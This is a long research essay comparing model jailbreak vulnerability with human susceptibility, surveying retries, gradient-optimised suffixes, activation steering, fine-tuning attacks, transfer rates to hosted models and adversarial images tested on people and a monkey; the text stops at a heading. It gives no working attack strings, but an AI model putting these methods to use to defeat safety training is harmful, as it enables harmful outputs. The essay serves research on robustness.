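# Gradient attacks, activation steering and fine-tuning compared with what can be done to a human mind

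## What white-box access adds to unlimited retries

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI and Google build chat assistants on these models, and before release train each model to decline some requests, such as help with building a weapon. Users have found ways around that training for as long as chat assistants have existed. They reword the request, put it inside a story, claim to be a doctor, or just ask again, and sometimes the model complies. An input that works in this way is usually called a jailbreak.

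Comparing how firmly models and people hold their values is unfair partly because an attacker can wipe a model's memory and try again as often as they like. (A value here is a lasting disposition to favour some outcomes or actions over others, whether or not a model has a mind.) Nobody can do this to a human being, and perhaps people would look just as fragile as models if somebody could. Someone with a copy of the model's weights can also calculate which input will change its behaviour, interfere with its activity while it runs, or retrain it until it no longer refuses.

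### From text to numbers and back

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then combines these numbers with its weights through repeated rounds of multiplication and addition. The weights are set during training and determine how the model turns input into output. A large model has billions of them, and they do not change from one conversation to the next. Each round produces activations, temporary internal values that exist only while the model processes one input. The last round produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the choice is random, the same model can refuse a question once and answer it on a later try.

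Training sets the weights. The developer chooses a score, for instance how much probability the model gives to the word that really comes next in a page of text, and a computer works out the gradient: the list of rates at which the score changes as each weight changes slightly. If the entry for some weight is 2, raising that weight by 0.001 raises the score by about 0.002. The developer then moves every weight a small step in the direction that improves the score,

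new weight = old weight + (step size × gradient entry for that weight),

and repeats this an enormous number of times.

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. It is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights, and it takes place after the model has learned to predict text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a long account of the dispositions it tries to train into them, including honesty and a refusal to help create biological weapons regardless of instructions. These dispositions have to be stored in the weights, because the weights are the only part of the model that lasts.

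### What resets alone give an attacker

A reset returns a system to an earlier state, so it has no memory of previous attempts. Anyone can reset a chat model by opening a new conversation, unless the product carries over notes from old ones.

Suppose that each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 693 tries and 99.995% after 10,000. Most people would consider a model that refuses 999 times in 1,000 dependable, but an attacker with a script will still get through. Such failures also occur in ordinary use, without an attacker. Anthropic describes Claude's replies as closer to policies than to individual choices, since many people send the same message, and a policy that fails once in 1,000 messages will fail every day if enough people send them.

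The calculation needs some randomness in the replies. If the software always took the most probable token, 10,000 identical requests would get 10,000 identical answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore uses random sampling in an experiment that isolates the effect of repetition. It sends each of 50 requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta, 100 times without changing the wording.

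Requests also differ in how likely each try is to succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, for both mathematical problems and jailbreaks, the chance of failing every try on any single item shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, as in the formula above. The average over many items usually falls much more slowly, along a power law, because some items have very low odds of success. If a request works once in a million tries, 10,000 tries give about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success. If it never works, more tries don't help, and the attacker cannot easily tell the two cases apart. After 10,000 straight failures, the attacker can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of success per try is below about 3 in 10,000.

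Resets also let the attacker learn while the target does not. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026) tests this imbalance. A program tried to talk a model into giving a false answer to a plain factual question, and the model started afresh after every try. The most successful program got the false answer at least once within eight tries on 48 of 50 questions. Oddly, it kept no record of its earlier tries, while four more elaborate versions managed between 45 and 47. Cai attributes the high rate to the absence of "refusal inertia", a model's tendency to keep refusing in a conversation once it has refused. That may be right, but every version of the experiment wiped the target's memory, so there is no comparison with a target that remembers earlier tries. The test also covered only one model, and it tested facts rather than values.

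An early version of the argument about resetting people arose from research on the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a leading Go program, which could not learn from its losses. The attacking program won more than 77 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, although human amateurs easily beat the attacking program. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, then studied a strategy that a computer had found in this way and beat KataGo without computer help during play. In *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy*, a February 2023 thread about his win on the forum LessWrong, two participants imagined experiments on human players that nobody can run. One imagined playing a professional, travelling back in time and playing again, millions of times,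 which the participant thought might or might not reveal a blind spot. The other imagined wiping a champion's memory after each game.

### Who can reach inside a model

Black-box access only lets someone send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets them read and change the system's weights and activations and compute gradients through it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on auditing AI systems, likens black-box access to crash-testing a car; an auditor with the weights can also inspect every component. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term grey-box access for cases where an outsider sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each token.

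Someone who uses a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own computers, has black-box access. A company that builds a product on another firm's model typically also has the logs and the standing instructions, but not the weights, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). (The paper calls this position "grey-box", a term that also has a quite different meaning.) A customer of a fine-tuning service, such as the one OpenAI offered for GPT-3.5, submits training examples, which the provider can screen, and can then use the changed model but never holds its weights. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model has full white-box access, which the developer cannot withdraw.

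| Who | Fresh conversations | Gradients for an input | Changes to activations | Changes to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Yes | No | No | Only through the provider |
| Holder of open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "No" entries for gradients are less absolute than they look, because an attacker can design an input on an open-weight model and then send it to a hosted one. If the input also works on the hosted model, it is said to transfer. Casper and colleagues counted transferred inputs among the most effective attacks at the time on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both hosted models.

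*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators who test new models for AI companies often get only black-box access, and have days instead of weeks to use it. Published white-box results therefore come mostly from open-weight models.

### Input, internal state, weights

With resets alone, an attacker has to guess at a better wording and test it. A gradient shows which changes are likely to help before the attacker tries them. The attacker calculates it as in training, but keeps the weights fixed and computes how a score, such as the probability of a reply the model would normally withhold, changes with each number that represents the input. If a request enters the model as 80,000 numbers, changing them one at a time would take 80,000 runs for a single round of improvement, whereas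 the gradient gives all 80,000 rates of change with about as much computation as a few runs. Casper and colleagues point out that several black-box attacks are slow ways of estimating this same gradient from many queries. Text is harder to attack this way because tokens can't be changed by small amounts, so the gradient can only help attackers choose which replacements to test. They use it to search for optimised suffixes, strings added to a request that make a chosen reply more likely.

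The attacks above change only the request. An attacker with white-box access can instead change the model's activations. In activation steering, the attacker adds or removes a direction, which is a pattern across many activations, to change the model's behaviour while it runs. Activations vary smoothly, so they don't pose the obstacle that tokens do. Casper and colleagues add that some failures are easier to find in the activations than in the input, because the model represents concepts more abstractly in its inner layers. The effect lasts only while the attacker keeps intervening.

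Fine-tuning changes a copy's weights, which carry over into every later conversation with it, so starting a new conversation no longer restores the old behaviour. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks, most of them forms of fine-tuning, on 21 open-weight models. For every model, at least one attack sharply raised its score for harmful answers while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

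Resets also make the other powers more effective. An attacker who ruins one copy of a model can reload the original file and try different settings, while a surgeon who damages a patient has no original to go back to. For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings and reported the most harmful result that kept the model competent.

### The argument in premises

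1. People who attack language models can, besides resetting them, optimise inputs with gradients, alter activations and retrain weights. (Empirical.)
2. People who try to change another person's values can neither reset that person nor do any of these things with comparable precision. (Empirical.)
3. How fragile a value looks depends on the powers of whoever attacks it, as well as on the value itself. (Conceptual.)
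4. So observed fragility alone does not show that models' values are less stable than people's. (From 1, 2 and 3.)

Premise 1 is well supported for open-weight models but holds only in part for hosted ones, through attacks transferred from other models and through fine-tuning services. Premise 2 is easier to challenge, because drugs, electrodes, injuries and coercion can all change what people want. It is therefore wrong to say that nobody can intervene on a human mind from inside. The premise should be limited to the claim that nobody can compute which change would produce a chosen behaviour in a given person, and then undo a failed attempt.

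Premise 3 is conceptual because a failure rate is always relative to a particular attack and budget. On this view, value stability is the degree to which a value survives a stated kind and amount of intervention, so the question of whether models or people have more stable values is incomplete unless it specifies the intervention. How much the extra powers of white-box access matter in practice is a separate, empirical question.

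The conclusion only blocks one inference, so someone who accepts it may still think, on other evidence, that models are more fragile than human minds. Plenty of jailbreaks involve no gradient and few retries. A stranger who gets a forbidden answer on the third rewording has used only methods that a con artist also has, and premise 1 does not explain that failure away, whatever it shows about the model's values. Ordinary rewording does not rely on a stronger attacker's work, though some apparently simple attacks do. Pelrine played from memory a strategy that a computer had found, and a user can paste in a string that somebody else computed on an open-weight model.

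One participant in the LessWrong thread raised a different difficulty, arguing that people have always had strong incentives to find exploits in one another, yet nobody has turned stage magic into a weapon. Another replied that the search has never been systematic because nobody can run an optimiser over a human mind. That seems right, but it leaves open whether humans have such exploits and gives no reason to expect that a systematic search would find them.

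Memory is the harder problem for the comparison. A Go professional who loses to a trick will remember it, and other players will hear of it, while a program goes on losing to the same trick until somebody retrains it. Imagining that a person could be reset between attempts means removing a real defence. That defence is imperfect, since people in abusive relationships can give way to the same manipulation many times, as was pointed out in the thread. Removing memory makes sense for testing how a value holds up at a single moment, but the comparison is unfair to people if memory counts as part of what keeps their values stable.

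## How gradients find text that overrides a model's refusals

The search for optimised suffixes grew out of research on images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on why such attacks work, points out that the calculation that trains an image classifier can also fool it. An attacker computes how the classifier's score changes with each pixel, then makes some pixels very slightly darker or lighter. People still see a photo of a bird, but the classifier confidently labels it as something else. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples.

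### A score, an estimate and a test

To attack a language model in a similar way, the attacker first needs a score. One particular full answer makes a poor target, since many different answers would do, so the usual score is the probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request. Models tend to carry on as they have begun. Researchers usually work with the loss, which falls as that probability rises:

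loss = −log(probability of the wanted opening).

If the probability rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, the loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.7.

Take a harmless case, where someone wants a model to begin its reply with the word "blue". Real models represent each token with thousands of numbers, but suppose there are only two, *x* and *y*. The token now in one position of the added text sits at (0, 0), and the gradient of the loss there is (1, −2). The estimated effect of swapping in another token is then

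(1 × change in *x*) + (−2 × change in *y*).

This estimate assumes the slope at (0, 0) stays the same all the way to the new token. Suppose the loss changes by *x* − 2*y* + *y*², which has the same slope at the start but bends upwards as *y* grows.

| Candidate token | Estimated change in loss | Real change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (0, 2) | −4 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −3 | −2 |

The estimate ranks (0, 2) highest, but that swap achieves nothing, and the best swap is (−1, 1). With an image, the attacker could take a tiny step, over which the slope is accurate, and then compute a new slope, but this isn't possible with text because no other token is a tiny step away from the current one.

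The search uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of token swaps. It then runs the model on each swap, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, computes a new gradient and starts again. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known version, greedy coordinate gradient.

Using gradients could be much more efficient than retrying blindly. If the added text has 20 positions and the model has 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000 possible single-token swaps. One backward pass, which traces the loss back through the model to its input, gives the gradient at all 20 positions, and simple arithmetic then ranks all million swaps approximately. Without the gradient, an attacker would have to run the model a million times in each round to find the best swap. The attacker could instead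 test a few hundred random swaps and keep the best, so the gradient's usefulness depends on how well its ranking finds good swaps compared with random sampling.

### What researchers found in 2023

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, asked whether a model trained to behave well still does so on the worst inputs an attacker can build, a property they called adversarial alignment. Two earlier methods of searching for such text succeeded in at most 8 per cent of cases against Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, which could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the searches were weak.

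To find out which, they used brute force on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, to build test cases known to have a solution. The better of the two searches solved only 11 per cent of them, or 31 per cent when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure against Vicuna was weak evidence that no solution existed. They also attacked models that accept pictures as well as text, where the attacker can adjust pixels smoothly, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text search would break text-only models too.

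Zou and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on that paper, published such a search a month later. It produced universal suffixes, strings that each worked on many different requests. They optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests, then tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98 per cent of them with Vicuna and 84 per cent with Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The suffixes also transferred to hosted commercial models. The researchers optimised several suffixes on Vicuna and another family of open-weight models, then appended them to 388 harmful requests sent to the commercial models.

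| Hosted model | Success with the request alone | Success with at least one suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

In the right-hand column, the attacker gets several tries, which explains part of the difference. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT figures were partly due to Vicuna having been trained on ChatGPT's replies. A separate filter may have blocked some of the attempts on Claude before they reached the model. After a certain point, further optimisation made a suffix transfer less well, presumably because it had become too closely fitted to the models it was optimised on.

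It is odd that an attack built on one model works on another, since two programs written separately seldom share a bug. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts one explanation from research on images: classifiers pick up patterns that people don't notice but that do help tell a bird from a bicycle. Different models trained on similar data would learn many of the same patterns, so an attack that exploits them would carry over. As evidence, researchers trained a classifier only on adversarial images, labeled as the fooled model had labeled them, and it still did well on ordinary pictures. If something similar holds for text, a suffix exploits what the model has learned and not just random noise in its weights.

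### How well the suffixes work now

Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publication and expected their own examples to stop working. Later tests have also found less transfer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested suffixes on 13 open-weight models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Models whose safety training consisted of imitating good replies were easy to break, even when they seemed safe in ordinary use. Models trained on comparisons between better and worse replies were extremely hard to break, even with a search on their own weights. In a talk, *Jailbreaking Aligned LLMs, Reasoning Models & Agents*, Reddy (2025) said that his group had seen no transfer at all among models trained on comparisons, and that the cause might be the extensive attack testing these models also go through before release.

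*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives more recent figures. It optimised suffixes on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and tested them on seven others. On Qwen3-4B itself, suffixes optimised for a single task worked in 61 per cent of cases, and suffixes optimised for many tasks worked in 48 per cent. On larger models of the same family, the rates were between 22 and 36 per cent. Outside the family the suffixes largely failed, with a best result of 8 per cent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The experiment tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, so the rates for refusals could differ. The models also date from 2025. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that the latest models are better defended against these suffixes, but gives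 no figures.

A suffix can be specific to one set of weights. *Snare* (2026), a paper on a defence, describes adding a small number of trained weights to a model, after which suffixes that had worked on the original almost never succeeded. Suffixes can also transfer better in one direction than the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked better on a Qwen model than Qwen's did on Llama. Llama was the more carefully aligned of the two.

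Published success rates for even a direct search vary so much that it is hard to say how well it works. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on 5 per cent of requests with Llama-3-8B and 77 per cent with a Mistral model, and attributes the difference to Meta's safety training. Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Homotopy*, got between 44.5 and 59 per cent with the same method on Llama-3 8B Instruct. The two studies used different requests, judges of success and amounts of search. Their Llama-3 results differ about tenfold for nominally the same attack and model, which suggests that any single figure, including a low one, should be treated with suspicion.

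### How much the gradient explains

If attackers without gradients do as well as attackers with them, white-box access is not the main reason why models look fragile. *Functional Homotopy* contains the most direct test of whether gradients help. For a sample of positions in the added text, the researchers tried every token in the model's vocabulary, ranked the tokens by their actual effect, and compared this with the gradient's ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random ranking scored about 0.50 and the gradient's scored between 0.50 and 0.52, so the gradient ranks the million swaps in the earlier example barely better than chance. For image models, the equivalent figure is usually above 0.90.

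The gradient still helped. When the same researchers ran two searches for equally many rounds, one with gradient shortlists and one with random ones, the gradient search succeeded on 59 per cent of requests against Llama 3 and the random search on 47 per cent. Against Llama 2 the figures were 63.5 and 37.5 per cent. A shortlist only slightly richer in good swaps is probably enough, because the search tests every item on it and the small gains accumulate over many rounds.

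However, a round with gradients takes 85 per cent more computing time than a round of random search. A gradient search with half as many rounds, which takes slightly less time in total than the random search, reached 44.5 per cent on Llama 3 and 53.5 per cent on Llama 2. With computing time roughly equal, gradients have no advantage on Llama 3 but still have a substantial one on Llama 2.

The details of the search can matter more than the gradient. Zou and colleagues compared their method with an older one that also uses gradients but considers only one position in each round. On new requests to Llama 2, the older method succeeded 35 per cent of the time and theirs 84 per cent. Another attack, by Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, needed white-box access but not the gradient with respect to the text. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to be less safe, found a suffix that worked on the copy,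 and used random swaps to adapt it in stages to the original. This succeeded on 99.5 per cent of requests to Llama 2.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient search with plain retries on 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. With no added text, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 46 per cent of the requests in 50 retries and to 65 per cent in 1,000. After a full gradient search, it did so in 50 retries for 79 per cent of the requests when the search used the usual score, and for 84 per cent when it used a new score the researchers designed.

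The advantage of gradients is less clear once computing is counted. By the paper's estimates, each round of the search uses as much computing as about 92 retries, so the full search uses as much as 23,000, whereas the plain retries stopped at 1,000. If failures kept falling along a power law at the rate seen between 50 and 1,000 retries, 23,000 retries would succeed on about 78 per cent of requests, though two data points are weak evidence for a curve. A much shorter search with the new score used computing more efficiently, succeeding on 64 per cent of requests with roughly half the computing of 1,000 plain retries.

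Besides needing computing power, an attacker risks detection. A company can notice an account that sends the same forbidden request 23,000 times, but it can't see a search run on the attacker's own copy of a model. A suffix that transfers is therefore more useful against a hosted model than you would conclude from these computing figures alone, though most suffixes now seem not to transfer very far.

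Attacks in plain language work at least as well as gradient attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. They call gradient attacks on text "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly. In one of these, a second language model proposes wordings, receives a score for each and learns from the result. Against one defence, the gradient attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time and the learning attack 98 per cent. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario. These results suggest that models would be vulnerable even without gradient attacks, though the methods weren't compared under controlled conditions, since the researchers chose whichever attack seemed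 most likely to work on each defence.

Zou and colleagues had already found something similar. One of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which their suffixes had failed with GPT-3.5, and the model then complied with nearly all of these requests. The suffixes were still attached, so the rewording may not have worked without them.

The argument from unequal access therefore can't depend much on gradients, at least for text. It is stronger if it depends on resets, since even an automated attack that only sends queries relies on them. Resets explain less well why attacks succeed when someone leads a model step by step from an innocent topic to a harmful one. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* cites a success rate above 70 per cent for one such method, and a large study by Scale AI in which human attackers remained effective over several turns. These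 attackers can start again after a failure, but within the conversation that succeeds they do roughly what a patient manipulator does to a human being.

### Text that gives no reason

Suffixes from a gradient search are usually unreadable jumbles of word fragments, punctuation and foreign words. But Zou and colleagues found recognisable phrases in some of theirs, including a rough request for the opening that the score rewarded. They had the impression that this happened more often when they optimised over several requests and models at once. Reddy describes readable prompts, written by the model DeepSeek-R1, that worked across different models. Perhaps models are more alike in how they interpret a sentence than in how they react to a jumble.

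Adding an unreadable suffix looks more like switching off a refusal than persuading the model that the refusal was wrong. The suffix contains no claim that the request is harmless and no appeal to a good cause. A universal suffix can't depend on the merits of a particular request, because the same string works on unrelated requests. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* found suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others. Beyer and colleagues report that gradient search mainly makes refusals rarer. When the model did comply, its answers were no more likely to be highly harmful late in the search than early on.

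Such attacks seem to reveal little about how a model would respond to arguments, and someone could cite this in defence of the stability of models' values. But the refusal did fail, and if stability is defined relative to a stated intervention, a value that gives way to a meaningless string is unstable against meaningless strings. Whether an attack that bypasses reasoning should count against a value is a separate question, which also arises for people.

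Readable text doesn't always work through its meaning either. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a search that pauses halfway while a larger model rewrites the suffix as coherent text of the same length, then continues from there. The result might look like an ordinary sentence and still depend on its exact wording. Paraphrasing it is one way to check. If the paraphrase works equally well, the model is probably responding to the content, and the attack has something in common with persuasion. If the effect disappears, the sentence worked through its exact wording, as an unreadable suffix does.

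## Optimised stimuli aimed at brains and human choices

Nobody can backpropagate a loss through a human brain, because nobody has the equivalent of its weights. A user of a hosted model doesn't have its weights either, but can still attack it with text optimised on another model. Researchers have tried the same approach on people and monkeys. They optimise a picture or a schedule of rewards on a surrogate model of the subject, then test whether the effect transfers to the living subject.

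### A substitute for the missing gradient

In full, the procedure is a loop:

1. Record how the subject responds to ordinary stimuli.
2. Fit a surrogate that predicts those responses.
3. Use the surrogate's gradient to change a stimulus until the predicted response is the wanted one.
4. Show the changed stimulus to the subject and record the real response.
5. Refit the surrogate with the new data and go back to step 3.

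Refitting matters because optimised stimuli are unusual, and a surrogate fitted only to ordinary photographs may predict responses to them badly. Some studies nevertheless skip most of the loop. They use an image classifier trained on labelled photographs, without fitting anything to the subject, in the hope that images that fool the classifier will also fool a person.

Most of this work uses pictures, where the attacker can take the tiny steps that text doesn't allow. The size of a change is also easy to define. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and

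size of a change = √(sum of the squared changes in all the numbers).

Turning one pixel from black to white changes three numbers by 1 each, so the size of the change is √3, or about 1.7. The largest possible change, turning an all-black picture completely white, has a size of √150,528, or about 388.

### Brief glimpses and long looks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used ten image classifiers as their surrogate because a change that fools many classifiers at once is more likely to fool another. They hoped this would extend to human vision. They also put a layer in front of the classifiers to blur each picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so the optimiser couldn't use detail that people never see.

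The 38 participants saw each picture for about 65 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The changes were large enough to notice, but someone with time to look would normally still name the right animal. For comparison, the researchers also turned the same changes upside down, which kept their contrast but stopped them lining up with the picture. The experiment had three pairs of categories, and most people saw more than one pair, giving 91 combinations of person and pair. In 61 of them, the person was less accurate with the optimised change than with the flipped one.

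The optimised changes pushed people towards a particular answer and did not just make the pictures harder to recognise. To test this, the researchers also showed pictures for which both answer choices were wrong, for instance an aeroplane altered to look more like a dog to the classifiers. People who had to choose between "cat" and "dog" picked "dog" more often than chance.

The pictures generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The visual cortex has many feedback connections, which the classifiers lacked, and with enough time these may correct the mistake. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to pictures that can't be found using classifiers without feedback. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Carlini and colleagues had the same difficulty when their text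 searches failed against Vicuna.

Some of the effect remains when people have no time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two copies of the same photograph, say of an omelette. They had altered one copy to push classifiers towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. People could take as long as they wanted. When no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, people chose the expected copy 52 per cent of the time. A neural network that was not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time.

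Since guessing gives 50 per cent, these figures are easier to compare with a simple model. Suppose the change settles the answer in a share *p* of trials and the rest are coin tosses. Then

share of expected answers = *p* + (1 − *p*)/2,

which makes *p* 4 per cent for people and about 71 per cent for the network. Inattentive participants will have lowered the human figure a little, but they can't account for a gap that wide. The network also faced a transferred attack, so an attack computed on its own weights would presumably have done better still.

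The researchers also asked which copy of the same pair looked more like a truck, and the answers shifted with the question. This makes it less likely that the 52 per cent result was an artefact, such as people tending to choose the sharper picture. Across all the sizes of change they tested, up to 16 levels out of 255, people gave the expected answer about 56 per cent of the time. The changes influenced people's choices when the picture itself gave no reason to prefer either copy, but even at 16 levels people made few mistakes when asked to name the object in a single picture.

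### The choice of wrong answers

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that experimental design can create much of the apparent agreement between people and networks. They mainly criticise a 2019 study in which Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures that look like nonsense but that a network classifies with high confidence. In one experiment, with 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, about 90 per cent of participants agreed with the network more often than chance, but matching it on two pictures was enough to count. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45 per cent of participants would have met this threshold blindfolded. On average, people matched the network on 10 per cent of the pictures, compared with 2 per cent for guessing.

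They then ran their own experiment with ten of these pictures and four possible labels for each. When they drew the three wrong labels at random, people chose the network's label 49.8 per cent of the time. When they used wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the picture, this fell to 28.5 per cent, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. For example, the network labels a picture containing a glowing orange curve "volcano", which is a sensible guess if the alternatives include "penguin" and "baseball" but less obvious next to "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People seem to have been ruling out labels that didn't fit, while the network picked one label out of 1,000 with more than 99 per cent confidence.

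This is a good reason to doubt that people and networks interpret nonsense pictures in the same way. It is a weaker objection to the omelette experiment, where the two copies show the same object and differ only in the optimised change. Dujmović and colleagues accept that Elsayed's effect is real but point out that it is small, with human accuracy falling by less than 10 per cent.

Their objection also does not show that human vision is robust. All these experiments used pictures generated with networks, and the human visual system may have weaknesses that such pictures do not expose. Finding them would require a surrogate that resembles the brain more closely.

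### Six days with one monkey

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, tested how far a small change to a picture could move responses in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. They used electrodes to measure the response at each of 21 sites, each of which may pick up several neurons. They fitted a surrogate model to the monkey's brain, used it to design the changes, and then showed the altered pictures to the monkey.

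They defined the sensitivity of a site to changes smaller than ε in a picture *x* as

s(*x*, ε) = the maximum of |r(*x*) − r(*x* + δ)| over all changes δ smaller than ε,

where r is the site's response, measured from its electrical spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appears. They averaged this over many pictures and divided it by σ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary pictures. Suppose a site fires 100 times a second for one photograph and 130 times after the worst possible change. If σ is 40, the score for that photograph is 30/40 = 0.75. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare a neuron with a unit in an artificial network, whose output has no natural scale.

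Finding the maximum is the difficult part. The researchers' surrogate was an image classifier with an added layer that predicted the 21 responses. This layer started out random, so the first day's attack was close to guesswork. The monkey looked at ordinary and altered photographs for a tenth of a second each, in daily sessions of about five hours over six days. After each session, the researchers retrained the surrogate on the new responses and used it to compute the next day's changes. Between the second day and the sixth, the number of responses available for fitting grew from 20,000 to 100,000, and the effect of a change of size 1 grew 2.7-fold.

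A change of size 1 is smaller than the change made by turning one pixel from black to white. The researchers briefly showed 50 people two pictures and asked whether they were identical. Participants spotted changes of this size 51 per cent of the time, and guessing would be expected to give 50 per cent.

The researchers compared the monkey's neurons with units near the output of three image classifiers. The worst changes to the pictures moved an ordinary classifier's units by more than ten times their normal variation. The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive, which fits the usual view that animal vision is sturdier. But the units of the other two classifiers were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's neurons. These classifiers had gone through adversarial training, in which developers attack a classifier throughout training and teach it to label the attacked pictures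 correctly.

The comparison also favours the monkey, because the researchers had white-box access to the classifiers and took the best of 100 attacks on each unit, but had only an imperfect surrogate for the monkey's neurons. Their figure for the monkey is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum effect, and a better surrogate could only raise it.

To avoid mistaking noise for sensitivity, they also counted a difference as positive if it went in the direction that the previous day's surrogate had predicted, and as negative if it went the other way. A neuron's response varies a little each time, even to the same picture, so averaging the absolute differences would have produced a positive score even for changes that did nothing. With signed differences, random variations tend to cancel out, and wrong predictions lower the score.

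Small changes to a picture could also override a neuron's category preference, meaning its tendency to fire most for pictures of, say, faces or hands. The researchers took pictures from the category that each site responded to least and altered them to raise its response. Across 17 sites, a change of about size 4 was enough on average to match the response to the site's preferred categories. At size 10, the sites fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The altered pictures usually looked nothing like pictures from those categories.

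The sample was small, with 21 sites in one monkey. Unlike the monkey, the adversarially trained classifiers had also been exposed to this kind of change during training. And an animal with sensitive neurons isn't necessarily easy to fool. Guo and colleagues suggest that later stages of the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons, or that primate vision is less robust than people think.

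### Why random tests miss the worst case

Neuroscientists had tested neurons with altered pictures before, but mostly with large or random changes. Guo and colleagues found that random noise affected responses at their neural recording sites significantly less than optimised changes of the same size did.

Suppose that a neuron's response to small changes is linear, so that a change δ alters the response by g · δ, where g is the gradient. The worst change of size ε points along the gradient and alters the response by ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. A change in a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, because there are so many other directions to point in. With *D* numbers in the picture, its typical effect is

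ε‖g‖ / √*D*.

For *D* = 150,528, this is 1/388 of the worst case. Trying more random changes hardly helps, since even the best of a million would reach only about 1.3 per cent of the worst case. Real neurons aren't linear, so these exact figures won't hold. But the gap is so large that a neuron can pass any number of random tests and still be very sensitive to a computed change.

The gradient therefore matters much more for pictures than for text, where it ranked token swaps barely better than chance. Without a surrogate, an attacker who could reset a person a million times and try random changes to a picture would still learn very little about how easily that person can be fooled.

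It also weakens a common argument for human robustness, that we meet millions of images, arguments and sales pitches in a lifetime and mostly keep thinking clearly. Most of those inputs weren't optimised against us. Advertisers and con artists do optimise theirs by trial and error, so a lifetime's experience is a tougher test than random noise, but it still doesn't test the worst case.

### From neurons back to perception

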